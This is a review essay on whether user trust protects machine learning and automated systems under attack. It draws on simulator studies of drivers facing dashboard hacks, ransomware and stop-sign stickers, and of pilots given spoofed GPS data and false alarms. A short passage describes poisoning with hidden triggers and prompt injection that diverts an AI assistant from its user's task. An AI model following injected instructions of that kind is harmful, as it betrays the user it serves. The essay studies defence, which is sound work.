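# User trust as a security objective in machine learning systems

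## The claim that user trust protects a system, and how to test it

People use machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data, to filter email, steer cars, read medical scans and write software. Most research on defending these systems against attack is about how to train and test the model and screen what goes into it. A smaller body of work is about the user, who can notice that something is wrong, heed a warning or take over. The user can also make matters worse by acting on a corrupted output or abandoning a system that works.

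In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, a survey of machine learning security, Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) treat users' trust as part of a system's defence. They define robustness as a system's resilience to malicious attacks and say that a robust system can inspire trust, which in turn helps users "to take appropriate responses to malicious attacks and to avoid incidental actions". The survey does not define "incidental actions", but the term probably means accidental or unsafe ones.

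Either half of the claim can fail without the other. Robustness inspires trust only if users can tell a robust system from a fragile one, which is hard to do from the outside. Trust improves the response to an attack only if trusting users do the right thing when the attack comes, and they could equally be the last to notice it.

The survey offers little support for either half. It uses threat modelling, in which engineers decide what to protect and from whom, to list security objectives. These are to protect the raw data, the features a model extracts from the data, and the trained model, and to prevent bias and misuse. The list does not include trust. The survey's chapter on user trust is largely about whether patients and drivers will accept the technology. It reports finding no research on how people react when the automated vehicle they are riding in is attacked, and no suitable scale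 for measuring trust in such vehicles. In 2021 the claim was an untested hypothesis, though researchers have since studied drivers in that situation.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

Testing the claim that user trust protects a system requires distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people use automatic systems badly, provides a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person could come to harm. Reliance is acting on a system's output, or leaving the system in charge, without checking. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

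Overreliance means relying on a system when it is wrong or compromised. In an example from Lee and See, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Underreliance means refusing to rely on a system when it is right, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. The habit does no damage while the machine is right, so it can go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

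Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand, including under attack. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) adds the requirement that the system's own trustworthiness cause the trust, and calls such trust warranted. Changing what the system can do would then change the trust. If a user trusts a model's predictions because the interface looks expensive, making the predictions worse will not change that trust, so it is unwarranted even if the predictions are good. The paper's test measures trust before and after altering the model's real ability, for example by handicapping it. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

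An attack amounts to the middle step of that test, carried out in secret. Warranted trust should fall when an attack happens, but it can do so only if the user notices some symptom. Much trust in AI models rests on test scores, a good record or an expert's word, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that this is essentially trust in the evaluation. That trust is warranted only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will meet later. Attackers try to break this resemblance, and Xiong and colleagues note that malicious inputs often fall outside the expected range. A user may therefore have good reason to trust a spam filter with ordinary mail but none to trust it against a sender who has studied it.

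### What people report and what they do

Researchers often measure trust by questionnaire, but the answers predict behaviour only weakly. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews the literature on how the two correlate. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

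Professionals also show this gap between trust and use. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports on a study in which 17 military aviators completed four trials of a simulated multitasking exercise, with automation available that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general propensity to trust technology nor their reported trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They handed over fast-changing subtasks more readily and followed the system's prompts more often when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result fits what Patton and Wickens found across many more studies.

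People can say they trust a system and still choose not to rely on it. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. For each of 20 mushrooms, participants either decided for themselves or handed the decision to an AI without seeing its answer. A right answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 points in one group and 25 in the other. Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions, although the AI was wrong about 20% of the time and they were wrong 44.8% of the time. At those rates, with the heavier penalty, delegating earned an average of about 7 points per mushroom, while deciding alone lost nearly 3. Afterwards, most participants reported a tendency to trust the AI.

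Other users say they distrust a system but rely on it anyway. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI answers, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics. Although they trusted human experts more than AI, they relied more on AI.

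Whether people use a system depends on more than whether they trust it. Lee and See observe that operators may not engage automation they trust because they lack the time, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, add that people may use an AI service they do not fully trust because they see no alternative. This matters for security because a clerk whose employer has replaced the old procedure with an AI tool may thoroughly distrust the tool and still act on every output.

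The questionnaires have some value. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores correlated moderately with following AI advice (r = 0.425), which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Ratings also mostly tracked behaviour in the experiments with the unhelpful assistant. Where they differed, the ratings were generally more sensitive to the quality of the advice, so people had often noticed that an adviser was poor without acting on it. One participant in the study of varied explanations explained why they looked at the evidence: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A defender would want a user under attack to check claims, and this participant did so because they lacked trust.

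### Attacks and the four outcomes

Security engineers divide what they protect into three categories. Confidentiality means that people can learn only what they have a right to know, integrity means that data and outputs stay correct and unaltered, and availability means that the system works when legitimate users need it.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts training data so that the model misbehaves later, sometimes only in response to a trigger the attacker chose. In prompt injection, which the 2021 survey does not cover, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the assistant from its user's task.

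Some attacks work by destroying users' trust. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack on an intrusion detector, a program that watches a network for break-ins. The attacker makes the detector flag so much legitimate traffic that people ignore its alerts. It may still catch the real intrusion, but it no longer protects the network because nobody acts on the alert.

Setting the state of the system against the behaviour of the user gives four outcomes.

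| | The user relies on the system | The user does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is sound** | The user gets the benefit | Underreliance: the user loses the benefit or wastes effort on checks |
| **An attacker has compromised the system** | Overreliance: the attack reaches its target | The attack stops at the user |

If more trust leads people to rely more on a system, it helps while the system is sound and does harm once an attacker has compromised it. Less trust has the opposite effects. An attacker who wants to deprive people of a working system can do so by convincing them that it is broken, which works as well as breaking it. So the claim that trust protects a system could be true only of trust that rises and falls with the system's condition.

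### Two measures of behaviour

A compromised system is rarely wrong about everything. A poisoned model may still answer ordinary questions well, which helps hide the attack. A test of user trust therefore has to measure how users respond to both correct and wrong outputs. Let *a* be the share of correct outputs that a user follows, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that the user follows. A low *a* indicates underreliance, and a high *b* indicates overreliance.

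The goal is a high *a* and a low *b*, which requires a user who can tell good outputs from bad. A user who follows every output has *a* = *b* = 1 and gives no protection. One who follows none has *a* = *b* = 0, which stops every attack but makes the system pointless. One who follows a random half of them scores 0.5 on both. For users like these, a campaign to raise trust would probably raise both numbers together. A trust score doesn't measure the gap between *a* and *b*, and the user who follows everything may well have the highest score.

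Measuring the two numbers takes some care because a user who agrees with an output may have thought the same beforehand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people can put high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Experimenters can address this by asking for the user's own answer first. The experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this and counts how often users switch when their initial answer differs from the AI's. Experimenters also have to know which outputs were wrong, which is easy in a laboratory but hard after a real attack.

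A low *b* does not mean that users have recognised an attack. In the experiments with the unhelpful assistant, even participants who learned to adjust their reliance were unsure whether false claims came from malicious instructions or unintentional error. Such users protect themselves but may not report anything, which leaves the next user exposed to the same compromised system.

### When a check is worth its cost

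Checking every output is rarely practical, so a sensible user needs a rule for when to check. Let *q* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *C* the cost of a check that always catches the error. Acting without a check costs *qL* on average. Checking costs *C* every time and prevents the loss. Relying unchecked therefore pays only when *qL* < *C*, that is, when

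*q* < *C*/*L*.

If checking an output costs $1 and an error costs $500, checking is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 1/500, or 0.2%. At a normal error rate of 0.1%, acting without checking costs an average of $0.50 per output, so the user is right not to check. If an attack raises the error rate to 1%, that average rises to $5, five times the cost of a check. Relying on the system without checking is then a mistake, even though the system is still right 99% of the time.

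Users may have no way of knowing that an attack has made a system less reliable. At an error rate of 1%, someone who looks at 50 outputs has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors, and someone who never checks outputs may not recognise an error when one appears. Users who trust the system because of its good record will therefore keep trusting it for some time after the attack. An attacker can also choose which inputs cause errors. A poisoned model might be wrong almost every time a certain trigger appears and almost never otherwise. The overall error rate is then of little use for judging an output produced when the trigger is present.

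Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of them, it is worthwhile only when *q* exceeds *C*/(*dL*), so a check that finds half of them raises the threshold in the example from 0.2% to 0.4%. Design also affects *C*. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which interfaces that made people think before accepting an answer could curb overreliance but took more effort to use. Reducing *C* lowers the threshold, so checking becomes worthwhile at error rates where users would otherwise sensibly skip it.

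The same figures show why the gap between *a* and *b* matters more than the level of either. Suppose a user follows 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and checks the rest. The user's average loss per output is *qbL* from the errors that get through, plus *C* times the share of outputs checked, or about 0.15 units before the attack and 0.61 after it. Someone who follows everything loses 0.5 before and 5 after, and someone who checks everything loses 1 in both conditions. The discriminating user loses the least in both conditions, while relying on the system less than the user who follows everything.

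### Trust as a target that developers can hit too easily

The main objection to making trust a security objective is that trust is a state of the user, so a developer can raise it without making the system any safer. Unlike encrypting data or hardening a model, a reassuring message does not change what an attacker can do. It changes only what the user feels, and may leave that user more exposed than before.

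Among its findings on good design, the survey by Xiong and colleagues includes a study of connected healthcare devices in which users' trust rose when providers assured them that their personal data would be protected. A provider with poor security can give that assurance as easily as one with good security. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. A company that treated trust scores as a security target would have a strong incentive to spend money on assurances and interfaces like these.

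It is less certain how far style alone can change behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how warm an AI was and how far it tailored its messages to the user. In every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving to rejecting after talking to it. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence significantly predicted reliance. Warmth and tailoring may therefore influence users less than developers hope or critics fear. But a developer can also make users believe that a system is competent when it is not.

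The best reply to the objection is to change the objective from trust to warranted trust. A reassuring message doesn't increase warranted trust, because trust that rests on the message would stay the same if the system got worse. A developer who wants more warranted trust has to make the system more robust, make its real condition easier to see, or both. Somebody must first measure the robustness, for instance by plotting how accuracy falls as attacks grow stronger. Robustness could then replace trust as the objective, but only if defences held. Xiong and colleagues describe an evaluation that used a set of attacks called AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had claimed robustness. Most tests showed less robustness than the papers had claimed. When a model's defences fail, a user who can see the failure can still limit the damage.

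Calling trust warranted doesn't specify what the user should trust. A driver whose car has misread a road sign should distrust the reading and trust the alarm that reports a fault. Trust in the output, meaning what the system says or does, is therefore different from trust in the safeguard, meaning the warning, instruction or fallback that protects the user. A questionnaire that asks how much someone trusts "the system" mixes the two. Lee and See allowed for the distinction when they described trust that reflects the capabilities of particular functions instead of the whole system. A closer precedent comes from research on alarms, where *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2017) treats trust in signals and trust in non-signals as separate, because false alarms and missed events appear to affect operators independently. People act on a detector's warnings and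 also take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, and an attacker who has evaded the detector benefits from that assumption.

This suggests narrowing the 2021 claim to the hypothesis that users under attack do better the more they trust a sound safeguard and the more readily they question the system's output. Evidence could count against this. People might be unable to trust the safeguard while questioning the output, so that one bad output makes them distrust both. Or trusting the safeguard might make them check the output less, so that an attack it misses does more harm than it would have with no safeguard.

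## Drivers whose vehicle is attacked

A driver whose moving vehicle is attacked may have only seconds to respond and may not be able to tell the attack from an ordinary fault. Xiong and colleagues found no research on this, but Zhang, Petit and Roberts had published a simulator study with ten drivers in 2019, and larger experiments have followed. Two of these experiments called for opposite responses. In one, truck drivers faced a dashboard full of alarms and had good reason to pull over. In the other, a ransom demand appeared inside an automated car that was still driving well, and drivers who took the wheel gave up a working system.

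### A truck with a hijacked dashboard

*Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025) reports an experiment at Colorado State University in which 50 people drove a medium heavy-duty truck on public roads. The truck resembled a rental moving truck and required only an ordinary US licence. The researchers told participants that the study was about identifying drivers by their driving style.

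A researcher in the passenger seat launched the attack about halfway through a 20-mile route, on a quiet road with a shoulder and a 40 mph limit. The speedometer and rev counter dropped to zero, all the dashboard warning lights came on, including the stop-engine light, and an alarm beeped twice a second. This lasted 60 seconds, or less if the driver stopped sooner. The attack affected only the instrument panel and its sounds, which ran on a separate network from the truck's main controls. The brakes and engine worked normally throughout.

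Seventeen drivers knew nothing about a possible attack. The researchers warned another 16 that one might happen and asked them to respond as they normally would. The remaining 17 received the same warning and a three-step response protocol, on paper and on a slide: check surroundings, slow down, pull over. Each group included both people with a standard licence and professionals, such as commercial drivers and firefighters.

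| Group | Standard drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped | Mean reaction time | Mean distance, standard | Mean distance, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 1 of 11 (9%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 30.29 s | 828 m | 520 m |
| Warned | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 16.12 s | 674 m | 312 m |
| Warned and given the protocol | 10 of 10 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7.53 s | 224 m | 254 m |

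The distances show how far drivers travelled between the start and end of the attack. Uninformed drivers with a standard licence covered an average of 828 metres, equivalent to driving at about 31 mph for the full minute. Lanigan had expected nearly everyone to stop because the dashboard looked so alarming, and suggests that these drivers took the failure for a passing glitch.

Reaction time in this study is the time until the driver's foot came fully off the accelerator. Drivers who never lifted their foot were given a time of 60 seconds, so the averages combine slow reactions with no reaction at all. The differences still matter on the road, since a truck at the speed limit covers about 540 metres in 30.29 seconds and about 135 metres in 7.53 seconds.

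Lanigan and co-authors conclude in *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, their journal article on the experiment, that awareness alone is insufficient. The stopping figures support this for standard drivers, since seven out of ten kept driving after a warning without instructions. The reaction times are weaker evidence. The protocol group reacted significantly faster than the uninformed group but did not differ significantly from the warned group (p = 0.366). Professionals mostly stopped even without a warning, so the protocol may have given standard drivers some of what professionals already knew from training.

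The perfect stop rate calls for some caution, because 17 stops out of 17 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 80%. Lanigan also filled the uninformed group first, to keep word of the attack from spreading, and randomised only between the other two groups, so the early volunteers may have differed from the later ones. The protocol group had received its instructions earlier in the same session from the research team, one of whom sat beside them as they drove. A driver who read the same three steps in a manual two years ago might not remember them or bother to follow them.

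### What the truck drivers trusted

The truck was not a machine learning system, and the human did all the driving. The study also varied what drivers knew, not how much they trusted the vehicle. After the drive, drivers answered a survey about how reliable and safe the truck had seemed, but the thesis does not report their answers. The reported results therefore cannot show whether the drivers who stopped had lost trust in the truck, trusted the protocol, or simply did as the researchers had asked.

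The experiment shows that a very short instruction can change what people do under attack. This fits the idea that users benefit from a safeguard they can follow even when they doubt the system's output. But the false output here was mostly warnings, which are a safeguard in normal driving. Drivers who stopped the engine in response to the warning light were following a signal the attacker had forged.

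Stopping was still sensible, because the drivers had no working speedometer, could not know that the brakes were sound, and had a shoulder to pull onto. But the same behaviour makes a fleet vulnerable to attacks on availability. An attacker who could forge the dashboards of a whole fleet could halt every truck whose driver followed the protocol, without tampering with the brakes. Lanigan cites earlier research suggesting that truck fleets attract attackers because the vehicles are so alike.

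The study could not measure how often the protocol causes unnecessary stops, because every driver experienced the attack. None had a minor fault, such as a single warning light that could wait until the next garage, so a driver who pulls over at the slightest oddity would have scored perfectly. Measuring unnecessary stops would require another group of drivers, given the same instructions but a minor fault or none.

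### An automated car with a ransom demand on its screen

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) studied drivers in a simulated car that was attacked while it was driving itself. The car could steer, control its speed and overtake slower vehicles. Participants could take over at any time, and the researchers had told them they were ultimately responsible if the system failed. Once the automation was on, participants did a word search with pen and paper, which drew their eyes away from the road.

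Thirty-seven people completed the study's three 12-minute drives, in varying order. One drive had no failure. In another, the turn signals failed to come on while the car was overtaking, and nothing alerted the driver. In the third, a ransomware message appeared on the central touchscreen as the car began to overtake. It addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data that the driver had entered before the experiment. Neither failure changed how the automation drove, and the car did not prompt the driver to take over.

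Nine drivers took over after the ransomware message and six after the silent turn-signal failure, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody took over in the drive without a failure. Payre and colleagues report that 73% of drivers left the car in charge after the ransomware and 81% after the silent failure. The difference was clearer in the side task, a word search, which 24 drivers resumed after the ransomware and 32 after the silent failure. These measures overlap, because someone who has taken the wheel cannot do a word search. The simulator failed to record some data from four drivers in the ransomware condition and five in the silent-failure condition.

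Scores on a questionnaire about trust in the immediate situation did not differ significantly between the three drives, and scores on a longer questionnaire about trust in automation did not differ before and after the study. These results are hard to reconcile with a companion paper, *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, which describes the same design with 38 participants and reports that trust fell after the failures, especially after the ransomware. On the situational questionnaire, drivers who took over after either failure reported lower trust than those who stayed in automated mode. They answered after each drive, so low trust may have led them to take over, or taking over may have lowered their trust.

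Many drivers misunderstood what the attack threatened. *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes* (2022) reports that, in answers to open questions, participants worried mainly about the automated driving and road safety, and less about their encrypted data, although the message threatened only the data. It is even less clear why drivers took over after the silent failure, since only one of the six who did so reported noticing the missing turn signals.

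The screen layout may have added to the confusion. The ransom demand replaced the touchscreen display that showed whether the car was in manual or automated mode. To get that display back, the driver had to press a button in the attacker's message labelled "Pay after my trip", which a cautious person would hesitate to touch.

### When taking over adds danger

One driver took over and crashed 4.02 seconds after the ransomware appeared. A single crash is weak evidence of how often this would happen, particularly in a simulator, where nobody can be hurt. But it shows how an attack can cause a collision through the driver's response, without interfering with the steering.

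The other drivers who took over avoided crashing but steered less steadily. After the ransomware appeared, the typical variation in steering angle was about three times as large for those who took over as for those who left the automation on. Those who took over also drove about 5 mph slower, which Payre and colleagues interpret as coping with the extra mental load. The comparison favours the automation because the researchers had scripted it to drive without mistakes, which a driver could not count on in a real attack.

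A simple rule captures the choice. Let *p* be the chance that the attack has reached the driving function, *H* the expected harm from leaving a compromised car in charge, and *T* the expected harm from a sudden takeover. If taking over restores full control, it is the safer choice when *pH* > *T*, or

*p* > *T*/*H*.

If a sudden takeover is a tenth as dangerous as riding in a compromised car, the driver should take over once *p* exceeds 10%. This rule resembles the one for checking an output, except that taking over can itself injure someone. In Payre's simulator *p* was zero, so every takeover added risk for no benefit. The drivers could not have known this, and a driver who believed that ransomware on the screen probably meant a problem with the steering could reasonably have taken over.

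Drivers can also stop the word search and watch the road, ready to steer, without taking the wheel yet. Watching the car hold its lane gives them evidence about *p*, and a driver who is already alert can take over more safely, which reduces *T*. Payre and colleagues suggest that some of those who abandoned the word search may have been monitoring the car like this. Monitoring is probably the best first response to an attack on a screen while the car is driving normally. The driver can then leave the motorway at a convenient point and deal with the ransom demand while parked.

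The truck drivers faced an easier choice because they already had control. They could slow down and pull over without a handover, so their equivalent of *T* was small on a quiet road with a shoulder. It would be larger in heavy traffic or where there was nowhere to pull over. Lanigan ran the attack only when no other road users were nearby, so the experiment did not test the first step of the protocol in traffic.

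### Attacks on what the car sees

Leaving the automation on is the wrong response when the attack affects the car's ability to perceive the road. In *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) tested this with 20 drivers in a simulator. Aliebrahimi and Miller later published the study as a journal article. The simulated car kept its lane and speed, but the driver had to monitor the road and intervene when necessary. Each participant completed four short drives, with a different attack in the last minute of each.

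| Attack | Drivers who noticed, of 20 | Drivers who stopped, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A bright light repeatedly blocks the windscreen and blinds the sensors | 19 | 13 |
| Stickers on a stop sign prevent the car from recognising it | 15 | 10 |
| The instrument panel goes black and comes back repeatedly | 19 | 0 |
| Traffic lights switch between red and green every two seconds | 19 | 14 |

The stop sign drive comes closest to an attack on machine learning. It copied an evasion attack by Eykholt and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers could make an image classifier misread a stop sign in 84.8% of the views from a moving vehicle. A human can still read such a sign easily, so a driver who is watching is a good defence against this attack. Aliebrahimi programmed the simulated car to miss the sign, so the experiment tested the driver's response without using a real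 classifier.

Noticing something odd did not reliably lead participants to act. Seven people saw the blinding light and let the car continue, although it would hit a pedestrian after about 30 seconds unless they stopped it. Three others stopped for the altered sign without noticing the alteration, apparently because they saw that the car was not going to stop. Participants did not respond in 34 of the 80 drives, and nine crashes followed.

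Aliebrahimi attributes the drivers' inaction during the light attack to overtrust. This is plausible, but the study did not measure trust. The drivers may instead have frozen, or not realised that a light in their own eyes could also blind the car's sensors. The reported share of drivers who noticed the unusual event may also be too high, because participants picked the event from a list after each drive, which could have reminded them of it or let them guess.

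The studies point to different responses to a blank instrument panel. Aliebrahimi treats a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks, because nobody should keep driving a compromised vehicle. By that standard, all 20 drivers failed. But the panel attack did not disturb the driving, and Payre's results give a reason not to intervene abruptly when only a display has failed. Stopping at the next safe place would address both concerns. Continuing to the end of a long journey with an unexplained fault would be risky, since an attacker who can reach the panel might also reach other systems.

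Drivers seem to have judged the attacks by their visible consequences. Aliebrahimi suggests that the traffic lights caused the most stops because people already know what can happen when signals fail at a junction. A blank panel has no such obvious consequence. The uninformed truck drivers with a standard licence behaved in much the same way, even though their dashboard gave far more warnings. Drivers could therefore underreact to serious attacks with only subtle symptoms and overreact to harmless but frightening messages.

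### What training and in-car warnings change

Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these judgements in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*. They divided 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 into four equal groups, which received training, in-car warnings, both or neither. The training was a 10-to-15-minute slide presentation about vehicle attacks, with questions such as what to do if the car changed lanes by itself. All participants then experienced the same events in the same order: a siren with no emergency vehicle nearby, flickering engine and airbag lights, and a car that swerved repeatedly between lanes.

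Training made the most difference when the dashboard lights flickered. Trained drivers slowed from about 38 to 32 mph, while untrained drivers stayed at about 39 to 40 mph. The in-car warning clearly affected speed only when the car swerved. Drivers then slowed from about 39 mph to 24 mph with the warning and to 29 mph without it.

The wording of the warnings may explain part of this pattern. During the siren and the flickering lights, a recorded voice said that comfort and convenience might suffer and that the driver might become distracted, but it gave no instruction. When the car swerved, the voice told the driver to slow down and prepare to pull over. As in the truck study, people responded more when they were told what to do. The severity of the event may also explain the pattern, since a swerving car would make most people brake.

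Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, analysed video from the same experiment. Trained drivers were much more likely to pull over, whatever the event. Training alone raised the odds about sevenfold, but that figure is very rough because each group had only eight people. Drivers looked at the warning messages but did not necessarily act on them. When the siren sounded, some pulled over, waited for it to stop, drove on, and pulled over again when it restarted.

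This is the best available evidence on unnecessary stops, and it is mixed. Good drivers pull over for a siren anyway, so those stops do not show that training made people overreact. Flickering dashboard lights are a better test because the researchers classed them as not critical to safety, and trained drivers pulled over more readily for those too. They had apparently learned a general habit of stopping when the car behaved strangely, but not how to tell dangerous attacks from minor ones. How much of a drawback this caution is depends on how often false alarms occur, which is also a problem for people who use phishing detectors.

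During the siren, trained drivers also checked their mirrors and shifted their hands on the wheel about half as often as drivers with neither training nor warnings. Fewer mirror checks could be a bad sign, because drivers should check for other traffic before pulling over. The difference could also come from how the researchers counted, since pulling over ended the drive for most people and left trained drivers less time to check anything.

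*Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* (Petkac, 2026) reports a newer experiment at Old Dominion University that measured where drivers looked. It compared people trained to handle attacks on automated vehicles with people given a placebo programme. The training used the same method as Wang and colleagues, in which learners make mistakes, correct them and practise until they respond well. Trained drivers looked more often at information that mattered for recognising the attack, and controlled the vehicle more steadily. The placebo helps rule out that any session with a researcher would have had the same effect. Better attention and steadier control are also more useful than a fixed habit of stopping, because they help drivers whether they need to take over or should leave the automation alone.

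### Matching the response to the damage

A driver needs to know which functions the attack has affected. If the automation has missed a stop sign or can no longer detect its surroundings, the driver should brake at once, because the car may give no warning before it makes a fatal mistake. If the car is swerving by itself, there is no time to investigate, and the driver's best option is to slow down while trying to regain control. If only a screen has failed and the car is holding its lane, the driver should watch the road, prepare to take over and stop somewhere safe. An ordinary driver whose speedometer has failed and whose dashboard is full of alarms should pull over when the surroundings allow it, even though the brakes may still work.

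A protocol that only tells drivers to pull over is adequate for most of these cases but works badly for the ransomware. In an automated car, the driver should first look at the road and at what the car is doing. A driver who cannot tell whether the automation is sound could then take over deliberately, with both hands on the wheel, before pulling over. None of these experiments compared this protocol with the simpler one.

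Car makers could make the judgement easier by showing the state of the driving system on a display that entertainment software cannot reach. A driver who saw a ransom demand on one screen and a working status light on another would have a reason to leave the automation on. The light would have to depend on checks of the steering, brakes and sensors that are independent of the automation. If it relied on the automation's own status reports, an attacker who had taken over the automation could keep the light on, and drivers would be slower to intervene the more they trusted it.

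## Pilots and drone operators given false positions

In satellite-navigation spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit signals that overpower the weak ones from the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) or a similar network. The receiver then calculates a wrong position or time and passes it to the displays, the autopilot and some of the safety alarms. Automation that depends on the receiver may have no other position to compare with the false one, but pilots can notice the error by checking the position against radio beacons, a compass or the view from the window. Aircraft already carry the kind of independent display that would help the driver of a hacked car.

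GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day, according to a researcher cited in a 2026 news report by KEYT. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes jamming, which only blocks signals, from spoofing, which supplies false ones, and stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable. Much of the risk therefore depends on how the crew respond to the false information.

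### Student pilots with false instruments

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, gave 30 student pilots false navigation data on three short flights in a simulated Cessna. On a flight to a small airport in Fort Myers, false course data led towards the nearby international airport. On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, a false speed and heading drew the pilot towards the wrong one of two parallel runways. Shortly after take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed fell to zero.

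The pilot had some accurate information on each flight. On the way to Fort Myers, the moving map showed the true position because the simulator could not falsify it. On the other two flights, the engine instruments and a separate airspeed dial were correct.

All 30 pilots seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues sorted the flights into successes, failures in which the spoofing misled the pilot, and dangerous outcomes such as a steep dive to regain speed. Results varied with experience (p = 0.005), but the paper does not report how many flights fell into each category or how many pilots eventually recognised the spoofing.

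The wrong diagnosis was not always a serious mistake, since a pilot who assumes an instrument is broken and flies by the others will stay safe. It was also a reasonable guess when the airspeed reading was wrong, because aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure and GPS spoofing would not normally make it read zero. The Tampa and Daytona flights test how pilots handle false readings better than they test whether pilots can recognise spoofing.

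A researcher used a stopwatch to time where the pilots looked. They spent 70.7% of the time on the main flight display and related navigation figures, where the false data appeared. Looking there longer was very weakly correlated with noticing the anomaly later (r = 0.189). Average response times fell from 52 seconds for beginners to 47 for intermediate pilots and 42 for advanced ones. The significance test for this difference (F = 221.90) appears to be a mistake, because comparing the group numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times gives exactly that value. The averages may still reflect a real advantage of experience, but the test is not evidence for it.

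Before flying, the students rated their confidence in GPS at an average of 4.78 out of 6. Advanced pilots tended to be more confident, but the link was marginal (p = 0.055) and significant only at the researchers' 10% threshold, not the usual 5%. An analyst also noted behaviour that might indicate bias, and judged beginners overconfident in GPS more often than advanced pilots, although beginners had reported less confidence in it. This would be another case of people's reliance differing from their stated trust, but it rests on one person's unvalidated yes-or-no judgements, which Durieux and colleagues treat as exploratory.

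### When pilots switch off their safety systems

An earlier simulator study, *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018), measured qualified pilots' trust after an attack. The pilots flew an approach to Munich that required a left turn 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For the attack group, the needle pointing to the beacon swung round 8 miles before the beacon, as if the aircraft had already passed overhead. Every pilot flew the approach twice, once after a controller warned that a cyberattack might have compromised the aircraft. The table shows how many pilots turned in the right place.

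| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacked beacon** | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Working beacon** | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

A correct warning seemed to help and a false one to do harm, though neither difference was statistically significant. On the flights without a warning, trust in the aircraft's systems averaged 3.95 out of 7 in the attack group and 5.49 in the other group. The attack may not explain the whole gap, because the pilots randomly assigned to the attack group were much more experienced, averaging 6,063 flying hours against 951.

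Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, attacked the safety systems themselves. They recruited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 and set off a false terrain alarm as each came in to land, about 500 feet above the ground. Twenty broke off the landing, as their training required, and the other ten landed. When the alarm sounded again on the next approach, most of the 20 ignored it or switched the system off. In all, 12 pilots switched the system off, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight.

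On another flight, phantom aircraft triggered the collision avoidance system, which gives instructions to climb or descend that pilots must obey within seconds. The pilots received an average of 4.5 instructions before switching the system to a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions. By the end of the flight, 15 pilots had left it in that mode and 11 had switched it off.

Pilots switched off working safety systems in 23 of the 60 flights with false terrain or collision alarms. The equipment was responding correctly to forged signals and could still have warned of a real mountain or aircraft. But most of the pilots who silenced the terrain alarm were sure of their position, and sudden climbs and descents to avoid aircraft that weren't there could endanger other aircraft and anyone standing in the cabin. Smith and colleagues consider the traffic-only mode a fair compromise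 because it stops the false instructions without hiding nearby aircraft.

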